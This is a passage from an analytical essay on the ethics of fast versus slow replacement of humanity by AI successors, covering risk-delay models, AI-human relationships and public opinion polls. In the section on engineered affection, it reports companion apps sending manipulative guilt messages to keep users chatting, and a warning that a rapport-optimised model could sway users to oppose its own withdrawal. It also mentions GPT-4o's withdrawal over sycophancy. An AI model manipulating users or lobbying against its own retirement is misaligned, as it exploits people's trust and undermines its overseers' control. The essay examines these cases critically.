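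The 2026 paper is consistent with the 2003 one, in which Bostrom already wrote that a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, since people now alive must survive long enough to benefit.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argues that the usual case for delaying AI misuses the argument about astronomical waste. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle the galaxies, but AIs that killed everyone could still build a civilisation of their own, whose members' lives might be worth as much as ours. That leaves the harm to some eight billion people to be weighed against the deaths that delay causes. Barnett would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not ten years to cut it by one. He concludes that most people who want delay rely on a preference for the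 human species, which is not a utilitarian reason.

This is a good criticism of anyone who equates human extinction with the end of all value. How much it weakens the case for delay depends on what an AI civilisation would be worth. If $k$ is its expected value as a fraction of a human one's, extinction by AI loses $1-k$ of the future's value. When $k$ is 0.99, cutting the risk by one percentage point is still worth a delay of 100,000 years. Barnett's conclusion therefore needs $k$ to be extremely close to 1 or above it. He argues that an AI civilisation could be better or worse than ours and that we have no evidence either way. But we know that human lives can be worth living, and nobody knows yet whether AIs are conscious.

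Barnett also argues that, whatever $k$ is, a delay that only postpones the same takeover by ten years hardly affects the far future, so supporters of delay must show that the extra time would bring a lasting improvement. Bostrom's models assume that it would when they let the risk fall each year.

Cohen's principle about keeping valuable things would support a preference for humanity, even over successors as good as those Shiller describes. Utilitarians don't share this preference, but that alone doesn't make it a mistake.

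### Growth and the value of a life

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, counts economic growth as well as years of life. In his first model, a society can run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but brings a yearly chance $\delta$ of killing everyone. It should keep going until

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $g$ now stands for the growth rate and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so $v(c)$ is roughly 6. As people grow richer, another dollar means less to them and staying alive means more, so at some point growth no longer justifies the risk.

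With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, that point comes when $v(c)$ reaches 10. If extra consumption loses value slowly, as with logarithmic utility, the society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make it 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, with a standard measure of risk aversion at 2 instead of 1, the society should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a 4 per cent risk. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, it should never start in either case. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

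In a second model, the society faces a single risk when it adopts AI. At the higher level of risk aversion, raising growth from 2 to 10 per cent is worth a risk of at most 4.9 per cent, and even immediate infinite consumption is worth a risk of only 7.1 per cent. If faster growth comes with half the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29 per cent. Most of the case for taking large risks therefore depends on longer lives rather than greater wealth.

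Caring about later generations does not always make Jones's society more cautious. If a fixed number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespans permanently doubles the population, and someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent to achieve that. Jones compares having AI with never having it, which explains the apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste*. If the same long lives would come a century later with less risk, that person would prefer to wait. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extends Jones's model by adding the option of a pause. Corrected code released in August 2025 shows that pausing is best in some cases the original results missed.

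### What the calculations leave out

Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's 2026 paper measures how well existing people's lives would go and largely ignores what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after them, and would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a small chance of killing everyone. In online discussions of the paper, Bostrom has answered similar criticism by saying that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He treats it as one part of a more plausible view, and thinks that part is worth studying separately. He has also accepted that people may quote the paper's conclusion without its conditions.

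Even modest concern for later generations changes the result a lot. In the example above, someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of the future could wait almost twenty years instead of nine. The risk of extinction at launch would then be about 6 per cent instead of 19.

Bostrom considers love for living relatives. An old woman might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be right for wishes about how long relatives live, but it leaves out the wish to have descendants at all, which extinction would frustrate for everyone.

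Some critics add that people want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that AI could explain the world better than anyone does now, and that most people already have little idea how their devices work. This answers a complaint about missing information. But Pretty Shield, the Crow woman who said she was living a life she did not understand, could have learned all about the reservation and still not known what made a life there good.

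Consent is a harder problem. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Häggström admits that giving each person a veto would amount to a ban, so he asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters. He also warns against applying a fixed risk limit to each new AI model. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

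Bostrom answers that a patient considering surgery also needs to know the odds, whoever makes the final decision. But a surgeon can operate on one patient and not the next, while a launch puts everyone at risk at once. A majority vote would still be unfair to some people. If the majority votes yes, a healthy child faces a danger that others chose, and if it votes no, a dying man loses a treatment he would have gambled on. The child has the stronger complaint, because imposing a deadly risk on someone is usually worse than failing to rescue them.

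The models also do not account for who lives and who dies. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can be read as the share of humanity that a launch would kill. The same calculation that justifies a 90 per cent risk to everyone would then justify the certain death of 90 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which almost anybody would call monstrous. The benefits might be just as unevenly spread. For someone too poor to afford the new medicine, any added risk of death shortens life expectancy.

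### Preserving the people who die waiting

If doctors could preserve the brains of the dying well enough for later technology to revive them, delay would do much less harm. If half of those who died during the wait could eventually be revived, the best wait in the example would rise from 9.4 to about 17 years, and the risk at launch would fall to about 8 per cent. If only a tenth could be revived, the best wait would rise by just a year.

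So far the second figure is too optimistic, because only several hundred people have had their bodies or brains preserved. Bostrom has said that present methods may be good enough, but that social obstacles keep the numbers negligible. Nobody has revived a preserved person. In 2018 researchers won a prize for preserving the fine structure of a whole pig's brain, but the chemical fixative they used rules out reviving it as living tissue. A person preserved that way could return only as an upload, and would gain nothing if, as some philosophers believe, an upload is merely a copy. Preservation would also not relieve the pain of people who are ill now, or spare families a wait that might last decades before they see someone again.

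Slowing ageing with ordinary medicine would make delay less harmful without raising these doubts. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90 per cent, they might reasonably put off superintelligence for fifty years, because most of them would still be alive to see it.

### Start date and duration

Bostrom's models vary the start date and treat the launch as a single event with no duration. His calculation could help someone decide when the Short Case should begin, but it gives no reason to prefer the Short Case to the Long Case. Jones's first model comes closer to addressing duration, since it calculates how many years a society should spend using a dangerous AI, but it does not compare a fast and a slow route to the same endpoint.

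When the length of the transition varies, much depends on how early in it the medicine arrives. At a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, these are the shares of people alive at the start who would live to receive it.

| When the medicine arrives | Short Case | Long Case |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the way through | 98% | 47% |
| Halfway | 88% | 2% |
| At the end | 78% | Almost nobody |

The source of the danger matters too. Haste may cause mistakes, but a half-finished transition may also be dangerous for as long as it lasts. If the first danger is $b/D$ for a transition of $D$ years and the second is $a$ for each year, the total is

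$$H(D) = \frac{b}{D} + aD$$

which is smallest when $D = \sqrt{b/a}$. To take invented numbers, let $b$ be 2, so that haste alone gives a ten-year transition an 18 per cent chance of disaster, and let $a$ be 0.001. The safest duration for humanity as a whole is then about 45 years. Someone alive today who wants the best chance of seeing the end must add their own risk of dying to $a$. If the medicine arrives only at the end, the best duration for that person is about nine years. If it arrives at the beginning, it is about 34.

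A later start can also make the transition shorter. Bostrom warns that computer hardware and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. People would then face a more abrupt change after a longer wait, with less experience with weaker systems.

Ending ageing would make a replacement take far longer. If everyone alive had a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying each year and nobody had children, the last of eight billion people would die after around 30,000 years. The 290 years between the Short Case and the Long Case would hardly matter by comparison.

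The deaths that delay causes are therefore a reason to develop the medicine early, but they are a reason to hurry the rest of the transition only if people can't have the medicine without it. A cure for Alzheimer's disease, for example, does not obviously require anyone to hand over the courts or stop having children.

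## Relationships between people and AI, and living alongside successors

Bostrom and Jones calculate how many years people would gain or lose by waiting, but people also care who they spend those years with. In a long transition, humans and their successors would live side by side for centuries. One argument for taking longer is that they could come to know, teach and care for one another in that time, so that humanity would hand over to its successors as parents do to their children.

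Parents raise a child and may need the child's care much later. In the Short Case, humans have ten years to bring up their successors, who then run everything and look after the remaining humans for up to a century. The Long Case ends with a similar century, but the upbringing lasts three hundred years, so all the extra time comes while humans still have some authority and something to teach.

### Mind children and worthy successors

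The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the comparison of intelligent machines to children. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that machines still needed "parental care" but would eventually take over from the human race. In an interview with the writer Charles Platt, quoted by Elon University, he said that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children does. But a new generation of children is still human, unlike a generation of robots.

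Moravec's later synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, says that people should give these machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Before that, "tame" superintelligences could support humans in a comfortable retirement for a while, as some grown children support elderly parents. But Moravec thinks the future belongs to "wild" intelligences that humans can't constrain. On this plan, one group of machines would care for people and another would inherit from them. The argument for a long overlap depends on the same beings doing both.

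The idea still has followers. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told guests that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since people could upload their minds instead. People who expected to live on as uploads would have less need for heirs of any kind.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, asks what would make a successor deserve its place. His "worthy successor" would be more intelligent, more capable and better able to survive than all of humanity, and would therefore have more moral value. It wouldn't need to have known or cared about any human. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that Faggella doubts people will have much control over the process but hopes for "a nice way of bowing out".

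Faggella held a symposium on the idea in New York in September 2025. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), a researcher from a major AI company said there that he would accept humanity's disappearance, because AIs trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. If training on human writing is enough for that, humans and their successors need not overlap at all. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the article, objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans.

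In *Human Extinction and AI*, the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose AI successors as insurance in case climate change or an incurable virus is about to end humanity. Some successors would be humanoid robots that, while living alongside people, each observe one person and learn that person's voice, tastes, affections and aims. Lavazza and Vilaça take the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to take the place of her seriously ill daughter. This learning takes time, so they say people would have to prepare in advance unless the threat develops slowly.

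Lavazza and Vilaça think that even unconscious successors would preserve part of humanity's value and might one day restart conscious life. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a reply, accepts that a fallback plan could be sensible because efforts to prevent extinction might fail, but doubts that unconscious successors would preserve much of that value. Few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if they could play brilliant chess. The same doubt applies to affection, because a sleepwalker could nurse someone gently for years without caring about them.

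### Caring about who comes next

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He thinks most people would be deeply dismayed, and that many would lose interest in work such as cancer research, even though scientists already do that work knowing they may die before it succeeds. Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of others after our own deaths, and he concludes that in some respects it matters more to us than our own survival.

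Scheffler's explanation is partly about relationships. If people who know you will outlive and remember you, the future can feel like a party that your friends are still enjoying after you have gone home, and not like one where you never knew any of the guests. Traditions and nations can have a similar effect among people who never meet. In a review of his later work, Greaves notes that Scheffler bases concern for future generations on love and reciprocity as well as moral duty.

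Scheffler is writing about humans, but a person dying in year 100 of the Short Case would have few younger humans to leave behind. Friends among the successors could give that person a connection to the future. This is a good reason for humans and successors to know each other, but a weaker reason for three centuries of overlap, because each dying person needs only a few friends who will outlive them.

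In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher doubts that even this much acquaintance is necessary. He describes another of Scheffler's cases, in which everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. People would still despair, which suggests that they care about more than the people they know. Danaher argues that AI "offspring" could give present lives the same meaning as human descendants, provided they shared human projects such as seeking knowledge, making art and relieving suffering. They might even do it better, since disease would be less likely to cut their work short. Parental bonds would help but would not be required, and people would not have to live to see these offspring.

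If Danaher is right, the period when humans and their successors overlap matters mainly as a source of evidence. Someone who has worked beside successors for decades has better reason to believe they share human values than someone who has only the designers' word for it.

### What the relationship would need

Companionship with AI can make life better without being a good reason to hand over a civilisation. To justify a handover, the relationship would need to last long enough to test promises, especially those that are hard to keep. Humans could learn within a week whether successors are polite, but they might not learn whether successors will look after powerless people until those people have already lost their power.

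Each side would also have to respond to the other, which includes being able to disagree. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users too much. When the company introduced GPT-5 that August, its staff had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. A model that can write a eulogy on request can also write declarations of love, so its words alone are poor evidence of what it feels, if it feels anything.

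Many nurses really care about their patients even though they are paid to look after them. But an AI company can train a model to behave in whatever way brings customers back, and no hospital has that kind of control over a nurse's affection. To be capable of caring at all, successors would at a minimum need to keep acting for a person's good when nobody was rewarding them, and many people would say they must also be conscious.

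### Chatbots and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest controlled studies of how chatbots affect people. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use of the chatbot and emotional dependence on it, such as distress at being separated from it.

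On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so something else, such as the time of year, could explain both changes. People who talked to it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, even after accounting for their initial scores. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum, and someone having a bad month might feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more.

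For the same amount of use, people who heard the engaging voice scored about a tenth of a point lower on a five-point scale of dependence than people who typed, though the advantages of voice faded with heavy use. Heavy users were more dependent if they discussed impersonal topics than if they chose their own. People can therefore come to depend on a chatbot without feeling any friendship, as they might depend on a navigation app.

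Participants averaged just over five minutes a day and received $100 for completing the study (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). Most had never used a companion chatbot. The results are so mainly evidence about brief daily use, and four weeks is too short to learn much about a relationship that might last for decades.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long study in which people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. Chatbot users were significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days, but loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because participants found the daily check-ins caring. If questionnaires can make people feel cared for, that feeling is weak evidence that anyone cares about them.

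### Mourning a model

People's reactions to losing an AI are better evidence of attachment. In February 2023, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that the change made users feel their companion was no longer the same individual, and that this feeling predicted mourning. In further studies, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to them than to their best human friends.

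OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o produced a similar reaction on a larger scale. The company replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Users quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) wrote about losing a friend, and one wished for "a chance to say goodbye". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said they had cried all morning.

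Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to classify them. Users described bonds formed through long use, and also argued that the replacement was inadequate and that OpenAI had treated them unreasonably. People who didn't mind the change had little reason to use the hashtag, so the posts can't show how common grief was among all users.

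These people's feelings were real, but they are weak evidence of how humans and successors would get on. A chatbot user can end the relationship at any time, while the chatbot can't leave and makes few demands. Humans and successors would have to share land, laws and power, and trust between groups depends on how they behave when their interests conflict. The company that runs the chatbot also controls the relationship. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

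The GPT-4o protesters were also fighting a small replacement, in which a newer system took the place of one they knew. Their affection was for a particular model and did not transfer to the next one. If successors became attached to particular humans in the same way, they might want those humans to have children and continue, and would then have a reason to oppose humanity's replacement.

### Engineered affection

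Attachment might also make people accept a replacement they ought to refuse. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional rapport can influence its users to oppose its withdrawal. De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found that the apps answered more than a third of them with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt. In experiments, such messages kept people chatting longer.

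A company that can do this when a user says goodnight could also do it when a town votes on whether to keep human judges. In the decision model, that would increase $r$, the risk of losing the power to refuse. A long overlap would give companies more time to perfect these methods, but also give researchers and regulators more time to expose them. Which effect is larger probably depends on who pays for the AIs, since a successor has less reason to exploit a person's affection if its maker earns nothing from it.

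### A long childhood

Living together for longer does not benefit whichever side has to obey. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected humans to keep the vote for themselves and use it to make robot companies pay for human retirement. He thought people should have few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because designers could build a robot to enjoy its role.

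The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a very different conclusion from the comparison with children. MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) reports his argument that our moral relation to conscious robots would be more like that between parents and children than that between strangers. Parents who raised a child to enjoy servitude would wrong the child, even if the child never complained. Nobody knows whether present AI systems have such interests, but anyone planning a three-century overlap would have to allow for the possibility.

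If the handover is steady, humans run half of all institutions on average while it lasts. For the successors, this equals five years of complete human rule in the Short Case and 150 years in the Long Case. If the successors could govern well from the start, the longer period would be like refusing to let a grown child leave home. Afterwards, humans would depend on the successors. Equal legal protection from the beginning would make the inequality less harmful to both, although whoever ran the courts would still have to enforce it.

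### Affection and permission

Even an honest and lasting bond would not show that replacement is permissible. Parents who love their children don't have to disappear when the children grow up, and loving children don't want them to. Moravec's advice to bow out when we can no longer contribute would be cruel if someone gave it to an elderly parent.

A good relationship between humans and successors is a reason for them to go on living together. Danaher accepts that people could create artificial offspring and continue to have biological ones. Someone with Panickssery's preference for her own kind could be very fond of successors without wanting them to be the only ones left. Supporters of replacement therefore need more than a good relationship to make their case. They could use Shiller's claim that artificial lives would be better, or evidence that people had freely chosen to stop having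 children. Affection for successors could influence that choice, and then it would matter whether companies had engineered the affection to get that result.

### How many people could know the successors

The table assumes that successors are present from the start, that a generation lasts thirty years, and that human births fall steadily from about 130 million a year to zero.

| | Short Case | Long Case |
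|---|---|---|
| Length of the overlap | 110 years | 400 years |
| Human generations who could know successors | About 4 | About 13 |
| People who could know successors | 9 billion | 28 billion |
| Youngest human turns eighteen | Year 28 | Year 318 |

The Long Case has about three times as many generations who could know the successors, not thirty times as many, because more than three generations are already alive when the transition begins. The two cases differ more in how long successors could know human children. In the Short Case, they would have less than thirty years to do so, and they would mostly know humans as adults growing old. In the Long Case, there would be three centuries in which human and artificial children could grow up together, and people could compare the successors they knew with those their grandparents had described.

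Since lives go equally well in both cases, the extra friendships can't make the Long Case happier overall. They count in its favour only if friendship between humans and successors has value beyond the happiness it brings. Outside these idealised cases, such friendships could also improve the handover, for instance by helping humans pass on more of what they value or learn which successors keep their word.

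A single friendship need not last longer in the Long Case. A child who was ten at the start of the Short Case could know the same successor for ninety years, if companies kept it running. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days. If each successive model lasted that long, a person with seventy years to live would outlast about forty of them, however slowly humanity was replaced.

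## Surveys on the pace of change and on being replaced

Unlike the protest posts about GPT-4o, national polls also reach people with no strong feelings about AI. Most of these polls cover the speed of AI development, and very few cover anything like replacement.

### Is AI moving too fast?

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Another 27 per cent answered "about right", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

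Seven months earlier, a survey of 5,119 adults for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) had found almost the same majority. Sixty-three per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent said the pace was about right, 2 per cent said too slowly and 16 per cent weren't sure. The AP-NORC figures leave almost no room for unsure respondents. If unsure people had to choose an answer in that survey, most seem to have picked "about right" or "too slow", so indecision probably doesn't explain the majority for "too fast".

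Other polls from 2026 had similar results. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 per cent said so in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

What people mean by "too fast" is less clear. They might want the biggest changes to start later, take longer or come in smaller steps, or they might only want the law to catch up. Respondents were also judging AI as they know it, and nobody asked them to imagine a transition that ends with humanity replaced.

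Some poll questions combine speed with another concern. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 per cent wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23 per cent wanted them to develop it quickly and accept mistakes. Someone who cared only about avoiding mistakes would join the 77 per cent, whatever the speed. A Fox News poll tied speed to national rivalry. In that poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

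### The Future of Life Institute's poll

The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, published a more detailed poll in October 2025. Bryson Gillette's report on the poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers 2,000 American adults. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe.

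Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support approaches that conflict. Among people who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, and at least as many supported heavily regulated development. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so some people must have supported both.

The poll also asked whether each of six risks was a good or bad reason not to build "superhuman" AI, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. Sixty-six per cent called possible human extinction a good reason, and 61 per cent said the same of a transformation of human society and values. Twenty-three per cent called extinction a bad reason, but between 22 and 24 per cent gave that answer for every risk, so some respondents may have ticked "bad" because the risk itself sounded bad.

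Answers about the benefits of AI are relevant to how much would be lost by delay. Eighty-three per cent thought curing diseases was a good reason to build AI as capable as human experts, but only 58 per cent thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI. The comparison is rough because the questions were about different kinds of AI, but people seem less attracted to the very long lives that produce most of the benefit in Bostrom's calculations than to ordinary cures.

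Before answering, respondents read that many AI researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in months or even weeks. They were therefore judging a very sudden change, and might have been less worried by one that took fifty years.

### Age, country and closeness to the industry

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64 per cent of adults thought superhuman AI should never be built, or only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. This group was older than the public as a whole. The 16 per cent who wanted development to continue as normal or faster were younger, and two-thirds of them were men. Bostrom's model suggests the opposite age pattern, because the old should be in the greatest hurry for new medicine. Older people may doubt that the medicine will come, or may care more about their grandchildren's safety than about their own extra years.

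Young people aren't generally enthusiastic either. In Pew Research Center's survey, 48 per cent of adults under thirty expected AI to harm society over the next twenty years, compared with 37 per cent of those aged fifty and over. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI. Axios found little difference between generations in their views on the speed of AI development. The difference between parties is larger, with 76 per cent of Democrats telling AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans.

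All these polls are of Americans, who make up only about 4 per cent of the world's population. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than thirty countries, describes Southeast Asians as the most optimistic about AI and the most willing to trust their governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Someone can expect great benefits from AI and still want to go carefully, but a worldwide vote on pace might have a quite different result from an American one.

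People close to the industry are more willing to go fast. Unrestricted development was supported by 52 per cent of AI workers and 39 per cent of technology workers. But 39 per cent of the people who knew least about what AI can already do also supported it, so familiarity isn't the only explanation.

People close to the industry also have different expectations of AI. In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Sacher, Cotter and colleagues report in *The AI expectations gap* (2026) that over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. Someone can expect rapid progress without wanting it, so these answers don't show what pace people would prefer. But they make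 other polls harder to interpret, because an Anthropic employee and a truck driver who both say that AI is moving at the right pace may be approving of very different speeds.

### Extinction compared with near-extinction

Parfit thought that losing the last 1 per cent of humanity would be far worse than losing the first 99, and he expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the second difference means treating extinction as uniquely bad.

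Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could recover from near-extinction and have a long future. In the last, participants were told that survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the percentage who treated extinction as uniquely bad in samples of 1,251 British and 855 American participants.

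| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

Most people agreed with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad only when they were told that the future would be wonderful. Schubert and colleagues think people usually focus on the victims and overlook what would come later. Among people whose main cause was preventing such catastrophes, 24 of 28 treated extinction as uniquely bad even in the basic version, which didn't say this about the future.

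The sterility version comes closest to the Short Case, because humanity ends without anyone being killed. But it doesn't isolate speed, since it both removes the killing and slows the ending. In America, the difference between its results and those of the basic version was also too small to rule out chance. And sterility that strikes everyone at once is very different from a free decision to stop having children.

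Responses to the very good future scenario are also a poor guide to what people think about replacement. Participants read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. Successors might preserve both and enjoy the good future themselves. Someone who thought extinction was uniquely bad because all this would be lost might therefore accept replacement, while someone who cared about humans in particular would not.

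### When the ending is gradual

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people in the United States and China whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. About 70 per cent in China and 66 to 69 per cent in two American samples called it bad. Between 7 and 9 per cent called it good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died.

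About half the participants had pictured a sudden extinction and about half a gradual one. Most had imagined a catastrophe with a lot of suffering. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but tended to think both were bad. Coleman and colleagues also asked them to compare immediate and gradual extinction, and report the answers in the article's supplement. This comparison addresses speed more directly, but people may still assume that a gradual extinction is gentler or gives humanity a chance to escape.

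In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a small but long-lasting humanity, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ended sooner. Someone with this preference could favour the Long Case just because humanity lasts 290 years longer in it, even if they didn't care how quickly anything changes.

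Researchers have also asked about milder kinds of transformation. In a 2021 Pew survey, 56 per cent of Americans said widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would be bad for society, and 13 per cent said it would be good. In 2018 Michael Laakasuo and colleagues published experiments in which people judged a scientist who uploads his mind. People who knew a lot of science fiction approved much more readily, so familiarity with an idea may make it more acceptable. However, these experiments asked about a change to one person, which leaves the rest of humanity as it was.

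### A survey that would isolate speed

None of the surveys above compares a fast and a slow replacement that are otherwise alike. A good experiment could start from the Short Case and the Long Case and randomly vary whether the successors are artificial beings, uploads or genetically enhanced descendants.

One group of respondents would read only how long the transition takes. A second would also read that nobody is killed or forced, that everyone lives equally well, and that the endpoint is the same. Both groups would say which transition is better, or that neither is. Suppose 60 per cent of the first group prefer the Long Case, but only 25 per cent of the second. Then most of the preference for slowness would depend on harms that people associate with speed. The 25 per cent who still prefer the Long Case might value slowness in itself, or they might not believe the assurances. Researchers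 could ask them afterwards whether they had imagined violence or pressure.

To detect a difference of $d$ between two groups reliably, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

people, where $p$ is the share giving a certain answer. If $p$ is about a half, detecting a 5-point difference takes some 1,600 people per group. A 10-point difference takes only 400.

A further question could use Schubert's method and ask participants to compare humanity continuing, the Long Case and the Short Case. If they see a far greater difference between the first two than between the last two, they object mainly to replacement, and slowing it down would do little to satisfy them.

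The researchers should also vary the start date independently of the duration, since people might prefer the Long Case only because most of its changes would happen after their deaths. To check for status quo bias, they could tell some participants that one duration is already the plan. To check comprehension, they should ask some participants to judge fast and slow versions of a welcome change, such as the end of poverty. Participants who prefer that this take three centuries probably haven't understood the question.

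### What the answers are worth

Even a perfect survey would not show that slower change is better. In 1958 only 4 per cent of Americans told pollsters they approved of marriage between Black and white people, but this was not evidence that such marriages were wrong. But where a change needs people's consent, their answers matter even if their reasons are poor. A company that continues at a pace most people call too fast is overriding what they want, and has to justify doing so.

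How much people say they want something also depends on how the question is asked. In one of Coleman's American samples, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked eight issues, reducing that risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. A majority who want slower AI might likewise change their minds if it meant waiting longer for a cancer treatment.

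Answers may also depend on how real the danger seems. A third of Americans expect the world to end within their lifetimes, according to *End of world beliefs are common*, and such beliefs predict how people respond to global risks. But people's estimates of those risks change easily. In another of Coleman's experiments, participants who had 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to weigh probabilities against consequences gave a median chance of extinction this century of 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among those without the training.

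Polls also include only people who are alive when they are held. A worldwide poll held today could in principle include about nine in ten of the people who would live alongside successors in the Short Case, but fewer than a third of those in the Long Case. Later polls could include the rest, but by then their answers might reflect adaptive preferences.
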